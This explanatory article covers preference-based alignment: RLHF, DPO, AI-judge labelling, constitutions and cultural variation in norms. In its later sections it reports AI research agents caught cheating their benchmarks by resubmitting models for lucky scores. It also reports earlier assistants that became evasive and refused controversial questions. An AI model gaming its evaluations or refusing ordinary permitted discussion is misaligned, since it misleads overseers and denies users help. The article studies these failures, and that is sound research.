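# When preference-based alignment still needs human feedback

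## How preference labels train a model, and where people come in

Preference-based alignment is a family of methods for training a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers use it late in building a chatbot, after training the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text and, usually, fine-tuning it on example answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers first used on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on text summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT, which could follow a wide range of written instructions.

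Comparisons are useful because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, and because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Tone and politeness in particular have no single correct version for a model to copy.

### From a comparison to a reward

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from many models. Two models were asked who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two answers and the choice together make one preference label. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer only has to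 be better than the other one, so both may be wrong.

A reward model turns such labels into scores. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, $r$, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links the scores to the labels:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

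Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under this formula, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score does not change the probabilities.

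Inverting the formula gives the gap that a given level of preference implies. If 70% of people prefer A, the gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If an automated judge reports a 95% preference for A, the gap is $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94$, about three and a half times as large. On labels from people who split 70 to 30, a reward model with a gap of 0.85 has an average loss of 0.61, and one with no gap, equivalent to a coin toss, has a loss of 0.69. A model with the judge's gap of 2.94 has a loss of 0.93, so it predicts these labels worse than a coin toss even though it correctly favours A.

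The 70% can mean more than one thing. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) spells out the usual assumption, that 70% of the population prefers A and each label is a random draw from that population. But the result would be the same 0.85 if every person wavered and picked A seven times in ten. Some labels may express no real preference, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues. The data seldom shows which explanation is right. Most InstructGPT comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to limit costs, so the reward model had one label per pair and had to infer any 70% from labels on similar pairs.

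### From the reward to the model's answers

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, PPO) changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without a constraint, the language model drifts towards answers that score well but aren't good, because the reward model is only accurate for answers like those in its training data. Developers therefore train the language model to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the starting model's.

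The penalty is not always enough. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found in *Constitutional AI* (2022) that their over-trained models answered most hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

The objective has an exact solution, and it shows what happens to the 70%. The ideal final model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ (and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one). The odds of A against B therefore grow by a factor of $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. Take a starting model that is equally likely to give either answer:

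| Preference for A in the labels | Reward gap | Share of A after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 95% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

Real training only approximates these figures, but they still show that an overconfident judge changes the model's behaviour considerably when the penalty is strong. With a weak penalty, the answer that 30% of people preferred nearly disappears even if the labels record their preferences faithfully, so better labelling alone will not bring it back.

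Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target by a shorter route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from that exact solution and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\bigl[\ln \pi(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \ln Z(x)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model, $x$ the prompt and $y$ the answer. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is impractical to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the reward of B is subtracted from the reward of A, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only that difference. The language model's own probabilities can therefore replace the reward model's scores. Each training step makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the change is larger when the model currently ranks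 the pair in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did as well as PPO-based RLHF or better. It still needs the same preference labels, though, so it leaves open who should supply them.

### When a model supplies the label

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, called an LLM judge, makes the comparison, and its verdicts are called synthetic labels. Bai and colleagues introduced the term RLAIF and the idea of a constitution, a written set of principles for the judge to apply. They wrote 16 principles about harm. For each pair of answers, they drew one principle at random, showed it to the judge with the conversation, and asked whether answer (A) or answer (B) fitted the principle better. The judge's probabilities for "A" and "B" became the label. After that, they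 write, the pipeline "is exactly the same as RLHF". *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise identifies the source of the feedback as the key distinction between the two methods.

An AI judge can give a probability instead of the bare choice a single annotator gives, but this helps only if the probability is sensible. When Bai and colleagues had the judge reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and models trained on them gave more extreme responses. As a crude remedy, the researchers forced every such label into the range from 40% to 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this cuts the reward gap implied by a 95% label from 2.94 to 0.41.

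A judge can also work from a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring an answer, often written for one prompt. *Synthetic Data & Distillation* (Lambert) reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Some criteria are nearly mechanical, such as including exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, while others concern engaging language or a thoughtful selection. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) describes a variant called direct-RLAIF, which uses the judge's score as the reward during reinforcement learning, without a reward model.

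Some labels need neither a person nor a judge. For a mathematics problem, a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. According to Lambert, it is not known how developers of the latest models mix human and AI preference data.

### Five points where people enter

"Without human labels" is easily misheard as "without people". The abstract of *Constitutional AI* describes the list of principles as the only human oversight in the method, and for labels about harm that is accurate. The project as a whole used people at five points:

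1. Writing the norms. The researchers chose the 16 principles, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way.
2. Choosing the prompts. People wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a model generated another 140,335.
3. Labelling pairs. People supplied 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. The judge supplied 182,831 for harmlessness.
4. Checking machine labels. The team tested candidate judges on 438 comparisons that researchers had written and ranked by hand.
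5. Testing the trained model. Crowdworkers made about 18,400 further comparisons between the finished models.

The claim that human feedback is necessary means something different for each of these. For norms it is close to a truism, because somebody has to decide what "better" means. Bai and colleagues say that a developer cannot avoid choosing some set of principles, even if they stay hidden. The choice affects how the model behaves. In earlier work they had asked crowdworkers simply to pick the more harmless answer. The workers rewarded evasive replies, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. For *Constitutional AI* they trained new models for comparison on the earlier human labels, but told the crowdworkers who tested them to favour answers that engage with the user and explain an objection. The researchers suspect that this change lowered those models'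 harmlessness scores, because the old labels had rewarded evasion and the new instructions penalised it.

The argument for having people write prompts is that a model cannot learn from comparisons on questions that never came up. Coverage can be narrow, as in the InstructGPT data, which was more than 96% English. But people don't have to write every prompt, since a model wrote three quarters of the prompts about harm in *Constitutional AI*.

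The serious dispute is about labelling pairs, because this is the expensive part and the part that LLM judges have largely taken over. Checking takes far fewer labels, but the sample of carefully labelled comparisons it relies on (a reference set) has to be right, or the check is worthless. The final test is whether people like the model's output. Ouyang and colleagues ran this test with a separate group of annotators who had produced none of the training data, and found that this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original annotators did. So one can consistently hold that nobody needs to pay people for 100,000 more comparisons and that people must still write the norms and test the result.

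### Labels that estimate a fact and labels that settle a norm

Whether a judge can replace annotators depends on what the labels are for. Some labels estimate a fact that one could check another way. For example, an annotator who prefers the answer with the correct dose of a medicine gives evidence about the dose, but a reference work gives better evidence. If a judge matches the reference work more often than annotators do, replacing the annotators loses nothing.

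Other labels help set the norm. For example, whether it is offensive to reproduce the swear words in a popular song depends on what the people concerned think, so their judgement is the evidence, and no reference work contains the answer. An LLM judge may predict their judgement, perhaps very well, but checking the prediction means asking them.

Coyne (2026) makes a finer distinction in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, give evidence about a fact or about what a community believes, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. The song lyrics call for evidence about a community. He argues that deciding whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election calls for authority, even though the winner is a matter of fact, because refusing to answer is a political choice. He leaves a chatbot's tone of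 voice mostly to the company that builds it. Where a norm belongs to the developer rather than the public, as in this last case, a judge with good written instructions may replace annotators who were only standing in for the developer.

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. How to interpret such disagreement depends on whether the question is about a fact or a community's norms. If two annotators disagree about a fact, at least one of them is wrong, so low agreement is a warning about label quality. But a split over norms may be exactly what the developer needed to know, so Coyne advises against validating labels about norms by using agreement between annotators or answer keys written by the designers.

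A written constitution does not remove the difficulty. People choose the principles, but Coyne notes that the model acting as judge relies on patterns in its training text to decide what "harmful" or "polite" means in a particular conversation. Those patterns may reflect the standards of some community that nobody has consulted.

A single preference label can reflect both facts and norms. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls preference judgements inherently subjective, which would make them all matters of norms. That seems too strong, since one answer in the South African example named the wrong president. But GPT-4's better answer was also longer and more hedged, and it advised checking elsewhere, which some users welcome and others find tiresome. The label records only that GPT-4's answer won, so a reward model trained on it may learn to favour the correct name, the caveat,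 or the length. Asking the annotator both whether the name is right and whether the caveat is welcome would separate the fact from the norm. Coyne similarly recommends breaking annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the annotators, instructions and checks for each.

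## What AI feedback can do without new human labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues had an AI judge produce all the harm labels, so their results are early evidence of what happens when a judge fully replaces human labelers on one dimension of quality.

### Replacing the labels about harm

The judge's comparisons came in the second stage of training. In the first stage, a model answered prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, criticised each answer in light of a principle, and rewrote it. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first named an app that would do it, then rewrote its answer to call the hacking an invasion of privacy and warn of legal trouble. The researchers ran four rounds of criticism and rewriting for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time, and fine-tuned a fresh model on the results. The criticisms were often inaccurate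 or overstated, but the rewritten answers were generally less harmful.

Crowdworkers then compared the finished models. At a given level of helpfulness, they found the models trained on the AI judge's labels less harmful than those trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of that difference may be an artefact of the changed instructions about evasive answers.

The same episode also supports the method, though. A developer who has collected tens of thousands of human labels under the wrong instruction has to pay for new ones. A developer using an AI judge can rewrite the instruction and rerun the labelling. Bai and colleagues did something similar when their models became too accusatory, rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction. They report only an impression that the answers improved. They also point out that people can read a short list of principles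 but cannot summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels.

However, their models differed in more than the source of the labels, so the experiment could not settle whether a judge's labels are as good as people's on the same pairs.

### The same pairs, labelled by people and by a model

Lee and colleagues at Google ran that comparison on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They started with existing datasets of human comparisons, 92,000 for the summaries and over 40,000 for each kind of dialogue, and had a large model, PaLM 2 L, label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2 L's labels, then used each to train a copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 XS. People then ranked the outputs.

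The researchers gave the judge every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results, because LLM judges often favour an answer for its position. Suppose a judge gives 90% to whichever answer comes second. Answer A then gets 90% in one order and 10% in the other, which averages to 50%, so the bias adds nothing to the reward gap. PaLM 2 L picked the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and PaLM 2 XS for 56%.

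| Comparison, judged by people | Win rate | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human labels against the starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels against the starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human labels against the starting model | 64% | 61% |
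| Helpful dialogue: AI labels against human labels | 52% | 50% |

The last column is an estimate from a regression on the ratio of the two answers' lengths. It suggests that much of the improvement in the summaries came from their being longer, with either kind of label, but the two kinds of label still perform about equally. For harmless dialogue, people rated each answer separately and judged 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% after training on human labels and 88% after training on AI labels.

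These are good results for AI feedback. The researchers collected only about 2,000 sets of ratings across all their comparisons, so they could easily have missed a real difference of two points, but a large advantage for human labels would have shown up.

The judge did not need to imitate the annotators closely to produce equal results. For helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted new human choices 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels, yet people liked the two final models equally. For summaries, the judge agreed with the human label on 78% of pairs, while annotators agree with one another on 73–77%. That comparison probably favors the judge, because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been confident.

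The experiment did use human labels to choose the wording of the judge's instructions. The researchers tried several wordings on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled pairs per task and kept the one with which the judge agreed with people most often. On the summary task, the judge agreed with people on 76.1% of pairs with one wording and 78.0% with another. In a direct comparison, people preferred the model trained with the second wording 59% of the time. A team with no human labels would have had to guess which wording was better.

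### What a label costs

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The first figure uses GPT-4's 2023 prices and covers showing the judge each pair in both orders. The second is based on Google Cloud's rate for classifying text. At those prices, labelling all 92,000 pairs of summaries costs about $5,500 with an AI judge and $61,600 with people. These estimates exclude the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the judge.

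The price gap between human and AI labels has since widened. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while an AI label costs less than one cent. Human labels are also slow to get. Lambert says a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries, and much of the early data is unusable.

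Delay in collecting preference labels makes them less useful, because they work best on answers from the model in training or a closely related one, and the model keeps changing. An AI judge can label new answers as they appear, or score them directly during reinforcement learning. When Lee and colleagues tried direct scoring on summarization, people preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained with a reward model based on the same judge's labels.

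### What developers do now

Lambert writes that synthetic preference data performs comparably to human data in academic work, yet the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. He suggests that human data may give finer control over a product or a model's personality, but says nobody has studied this. The laboratories have private results that outsiders lack, but Lambert thinks they probably spend millions of dollars on human data that never reaches a final model. Their spending is therefore weak evidence that human labels work better.

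Open-model developers have gone further towards synthetic data. UltraFeedback, the first prominent synthetic preference dataset, did much to popularize DPO, and many new teams skip human labelling altogether. NVIDIA is an exception. For several Nemotron models, it combined human preferences bought from the data company Scale AI with feedback from language models. Its HelpSteer collections are the largest recent human preference datasets that are publicly available. But according to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it.

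Anthropic has published the constitution that guides its labelling. According to Anthropic's January 2026 post, *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses it at various stages of training, and its model Claude uses it to construct many kinds of synthetic training data. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, lists ranking responses among the training uses, which is the annotator's job in RLHF. The 2022 version had 16 principles; Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the new one at over 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words). He also reports that a user extracted an earlier version from Claude Opus 4.5 before Anthropic had published it, and that Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed the company had trained the model on it.

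By all accounts, people still create the benchmarks and correct answers that judges' scores depend on, write prompts, and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. The proportions of human and AI work are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether helpfulness labels still come from people, as they did in 2022.

### Automating the research as well as the labels

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) went beyond labelling and let AI agents design the training. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures: sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty.

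For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about half an hour, and received a score based on three to five public benchmarks. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use benchmark data. Nearly all the methods used training data built from the small model's own answers and from labels that a rule could assign. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO, so the agents were often doing preference training without new annotators.

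The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every case, to Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in adversarial conversations.

As a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues rightly decline to call this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents saw a score after every attempt. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which makes it look better than it is.

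The agents cost about $4 an hour each in model use, and the researchers cost $150 an hour. Comparing the hourly rates overstates the saving, because five agents running for 48 hours cost $960, not much less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The graphics processors cost extra.

In a further experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The data consisted of about 2,400 examples from templates and public datasets, whereas Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the agent had been optimising for this audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training, so the result doesn't mean that 2,400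 examples can replace the rest of the process.

In this study, people defined each failure and contributed a set of validated tests for it. The human baseline consisted of researchers' ideas, so the study offers little evidence on whether those tests could have been made without annotators' judgements. The results suggest that once good tests exist, a developer can fix a known fault without collecting new preference labels.

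### Does a written constitution make labels redundant?

AI feedback can arguably replace new human labels when the purpose of those labels is to convey a norm that is already written down. A capable model can read the norm directly, so the labels would add nothing.

This is partly right. Annotators also work from written instructions, so the judge only replaces them in applying those instructions. People don't always apply them better, as the labels that rewarded evasion showed.

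But the argument leaves out how the principles were written. Singh (2026), in *Scaling Up AI Alignment*, counts hand-written rules as a form of human feedback, and the history of *Constitutional AI* supports her. Its principles went through several versions, and somebody had to read the accusatory answers and dislike them before anyone knew which principle to rewrite. That was a human judgement about the model's answers, even if nobody recorded it as a preference label.

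The text also contains choices its writers may not have noticed making. *Constitutional AI* drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison, so a concern that appeared in four of them would influence about a quarter of the labels, whether or not anybody intended to give it that much weight. Many of the principles were quite similar to one another.

Somebody also has to interpret the constitution's wording. One principle told the judge to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". If a user shares a business plan that will probably lose their savings, the friendly answer and the ethical answer may differ, and the principle does not rank them. A longer constitution can settle more of these conflicts, and the 2026 text sets out core priorities and a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. But Azar also describes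 a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, which leaves more to interpret in each case.

In Anthropic's case, the model interpreting the text also helped write it. *Claude's constitution* records that Askell wrote most of the text, Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and several Claude models contributed. Claude then uses the text to produce training data for later versions. If Claude misinterprets a passage, the error could pass into the training data and then into the next judge, and comparing the two models' interpretations would not reveal it.

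A constitution can replace human labels that would only repeat what it plainly states. Where it is vague or its principles conflict, people have to check that the AI judge applies it as intended. Who should check depends on whether the norm is the company's or the public's.

### When a judge can replace annotators

AI feedback can most safely replace human labels where a program can check the answer. Lambert's example is a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with g. A developer can have a model write one poem with that constraint in the prompt and another without it, and label the first as better. No annotator could improve on this label for the constraint itself, but it doesn't show which poem is more pleasant to read.

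When no program can check an output, the AI judge needs an existing written norm that is detailed enough to decide the case. Otherwise it applies the standards in its training text, and Liu and colleagues list the effect of such bias on later training as one of the key questions about RLAIF.

AI feedback can work even when the judge is no stronger than the model it trains, although a stronger judge is often given as a third condition. Larger judges agreed with people more often on the summaries, at 78.0% for PaLM 2 L, 73.8% for PaLM 2 S and 62.7% for PaLM 2 XS. But when Lee and colleagues used PaLM 2 XS to train a model of the same size, people preferred the result to the starting model 68% of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71% achieved with the PaLM 2 L judge. On helpful dialogue, a model improved when trained on scores from an exact copy of its starting version,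 with a win rate of 66%.

A weak judge can work because random errors tend to cancel out. If a judge picks the better answer 63% of the time and its mistakes have no pattern, the Bradley-Terry gap is $\ln(0.63/0.37) = 0.53$. That is smaller than it should be, but it has the correct sign, and more labels will estimate it more precisely. More labels don't correct a bias, however. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, they only train the reward model to favour length more reliably.

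Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. The rule understates human bias, since people's labels also reward length and flattery, as he notes elsewhere. But it explains why a stronger judge matters most for facts. A model that has learned a false statement as fact will probably not penalize it in another model's answer, however many pairs it labels. Lee and colleagues themselves regard trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

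The last condition is that somebody can easily find the judge's mistakes. Chen and colleagues had benchmarks, a hidden test and a monitor, which caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concerns work without such checks, where the output looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. The developer then believes the model is safe when it isn't. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such work, and add that agents have nothing to optimise against when a failure is so new or rare that no test for it exists.

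People often discover new failures by chance, while reading the model's answers. Bai and colleagues warned in 2022 that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not thoroughly observed. Annotators read thousands of answers, so a developer who stops employing them has to arrange for others to read them.

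## Norms that vary with context, culture and the people asked

An LLM judge can agree with people most of the time and still misjudge what one group finds acceptable. If a group supplies 10% of the test labels and disagrees with everyone else on 10% of items, a judge that ignores the group loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy, but it is wrong on 10% of items for that group.

Such errors can arise in three ways. For example, a user might ask whether to open a present in front of the person who gave it. Waiting might seem cold in some places, while opening it at once might seem greedy in others. The judge may lack information about where the user is or what the local customs are. It may have this information and still reward an answer that fits another country's manners. Or people in the user's own town may disagree, so that no single answer is right. Supplying the missing information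 helps only in the first case. If the judge applies the wrong norm, people who live by the right one have to check its judgments, and where people disagree, the labels have to record the disagreement.

### When the judge lacks the context

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) took 1,636 cultural norms from three existing collections and had language models write social situations in which a norm applies but nobody mentions it. Discarding situations that gave the norm away or contained too few clues left 4,192 questions covering 19 cultures. The NormCompass test set consists of 222 questions from this collection.

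GPT-5.6 Sol was given the relevant norm and scored each answer on NormCompass from 1 to 5. Its scores agreed with people's about as well as people's scores agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.73 between the model and people and 0.70 among people.

General-purpose reward models were not given the norm. Yuan and colleagues had language models write 16 answers to each question, let a reward model pick one, and graded the pick. On a second benchmark, CultureForest, picking at random scored 56.93. All seven general reward models scored lower, between 54.45 and 56.23, and every one did worse when choosing from 16 answers than from 8. More answers should help a good reward model, but they give a bad one more to overrate. On NormCompass, the same models did as well as random selection or slightly better.

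Reinforcement learning made the problem much larger. After training with one of the general reward models, Qwen3-4B improved from 3.27 to 3.52 on NormCompass but fell from 56.2 to 24.0 on CultureForest. With the reward model that Yuan and colleagues built for cultural situations, it reached 3.69 on NormCompass and 57.6 on CultureForest.

That reward model learned entirely from synthetic labels. The automatic evaluator scored both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one counted as preferred. Some of the model's lead on NormCompass may exist because the same evaluator supplied both the training labels and the test scores, but CultureForest has its own grading method. So synthetic labels made up for the missing context in this case, where the norms were already written down.

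### When the judge applies another group's norm

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built CARB, a benchmark well suited to catching this error. It has 8,576 sets of four answers, covering ten cultures and four domains: everyday cultural knowledge, values, safety and idiomatic language. One answer in each set suits the culture. The researchers produced the other three by deliberately giving language models reference material that did not match the culture.

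The best judge, Qwen3-235B, picked the right answer 76.5% of the time and GPT-4.1 75.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. Qwen's accuracy ranged from 69.9% in Arabic to 83.4% in German. The leading reward models did consistently well on safety. They did worst on values, where their scores varied widely between cultures.

A reward model's score on a general benchmark is a poor guide to how well it handles cultural differences. Qwen scored 92.3% on the Arabic, Chinese and Japanese parts of M-RewardBench, a general benchmark translated into many languages, but 76.0% on the same parts of CARB. The raw figures exaggerate the difference because M-RewardBench offers two answers and CARB offers four. If guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 100, Qwen gets 85 on M-RewardBench and 68 on CARB, still a large gap. Zhang and colleagues also trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. CARB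 scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in how the resulting models did on cultural tests, while M-RewardBench scores accounted for less than 10%.

This is partly because weak reward models respond to the wrong features. The researchers altered answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. Some edits changed the central cultural fact, while others were incidental, removing the culture's name, translating the answer or rephrasing it. The best reward models' scores moved most when the fact changed. The weaker models reacted more to the incidental edits, so they may reward an answer for naming the right culture whether or not it describes that culture correctly.

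Training can reduce this. When Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to write out criteria for the culture before choosing, its CARB score on the three languages rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. But their training data still included human preference labels, from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset.

A developer could also tell the judge what the user values. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 288 invented users. Each user had one of 18 value profiles, taken from answers to the World Values Survey (an international survey of people's beliefs), and one of 16 sets of style preferences, such as for concise or warm answers. GPT-4o wrote answers to 24 prompts in versions that fitted or clashed with these profiles, which gave 165,888 comparisons.

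Given a user's full profile of about 200 statements about values, none of the six judges chose correctly more than 75% of the time. Given only the relevant statements, the best judge exceeded 99%. That second figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly under the same condition. The drop still shows that the judges could apply a value when they saw it alone but often failed to pick it out of a longer description.

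Without any profile, the judges tended to favour secular answers, such as those that gave God little importance. When one answer matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, they chose the style match more often, by an average of 33 percentage points. A religious user who likes short answers would therefore tend to get short, secular ones. The judges were GPT-4.1-Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, and four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so stronger models may well use long profiles better.

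### When people disagree

PRISM, the 2024 dataset that supplied the example about the South African president, is the main source of preferences from many countries. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that it covers 1,500 people from 75 countries and shows that their preferences are subjective and depend on context. But each participant rated answers in their own conversation with a chatbot, so only one person rated each answer. PRISM can therefore show that groups differ on average, but not whether two people would disagree about the same answer.

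Comparing norms across cultures requires people from different places to rate the same items. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographics and their countries. Only eight qualified, including PRISM. They grouped countries by the Inglehart-Welzel map, which uses the World Values Survey to place countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (a concern with physical and economic security) to self-expression.

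In six of the eight datasets, knowing a rater's cultural zone helped predict their ratings, even after controlling for age, gender and, where known, ethnicity. The effect was modest, with culture reducing the unexplained variation between raters by less than 5% on average.

An effect that is small on average can still be large for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues divided the map into four quadrants and looked for items that raters from exactly one quadrant would probably consider unsafe. One was a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expression countries found it offensive, while all five from traditional, self-expression countries did.

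To allow for such small numbers, the researchers estimated the probability that most people in each quadrant would object. If $k$ of $n$ raters object, the estimated share of the whole quadrant that would object follows a Beta$(1+k,\ 1+n-k)$ distribution. When five of five raters object, the probability that this share exceeds one half is $1 - 0.5^6$, or 98.4%. When none of eight object, it is $0.5^9$, or 0.2%. If these are the only two quadrants considered, the probability that most people would object in the traditional quadrant but not in the other is $0.984 \times 0.998$, about 98%.

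An item counted as culturally sensitive if this probability exceeded 50%. In the four datasets with good coverage of many items, 11–14% of items qualified, and Saakyan and colleagues summarize the share as roughly 10%. The threshold is low, since three objections out of three in one quadrant and one out of three in another already give a probability of 64%. With a threshold of 70%, the share of sensitive items falls to about 3%. Even 3% would matter to a developer who recruits all its annotators in one quadrant, because those annotators would pass these items as safe.

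Disagreement is also common within one country. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). The researchers deliberately chose many borderline prompts, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. Prompt content explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, and men and more educated people gave lower ones, but such traits only weakly predict how a person will rate a prompt.

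Ordinary preference data contains disagreement too. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu et al.) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples. Error explained fewer than a quarter of these disagreements.

### What a reward model learns from a 60/40 split

If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the correct reward gap is 0.41. To see how training finds it, let $p$ be the share of labels that favour A and $g$ the reward gap. The average loss and its slope are

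$$L(g) = -p\ln\sigma(g) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-g), \qquad \frac{dL}{dg} = \sigma(g) - p$$

Training changes the gap until the slope is zero, which happens when $\sigma(g) = p$. With $p = 0.6$, the gap settles at 0.41.

If a judge labels many such pairs and picks A every time, $p = 1$ and the slope is $\sigma(g) - 1$, which is negative for every finite gap. A larger gap therefore always lowers the loss, so the gap keeps growing until the developer stops training or something else limits it.

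| Reward gap | Loss on the judge's labels | Loss on labels from the 60/40 population | Share of A after training, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.93 | 88% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.01 | 99% |

The last column assumes, as before, a starting model that is equally likely to give either answer. Measured by the judge's own labels, the model keeps improving during training, even as it stops giving the answer that 40% of people prefer. An accuracy test doesn't reveal the problem either, because the judge always agrees with the majority and matches 60% of individual labels, the most any judge can achieve by picking one answer.

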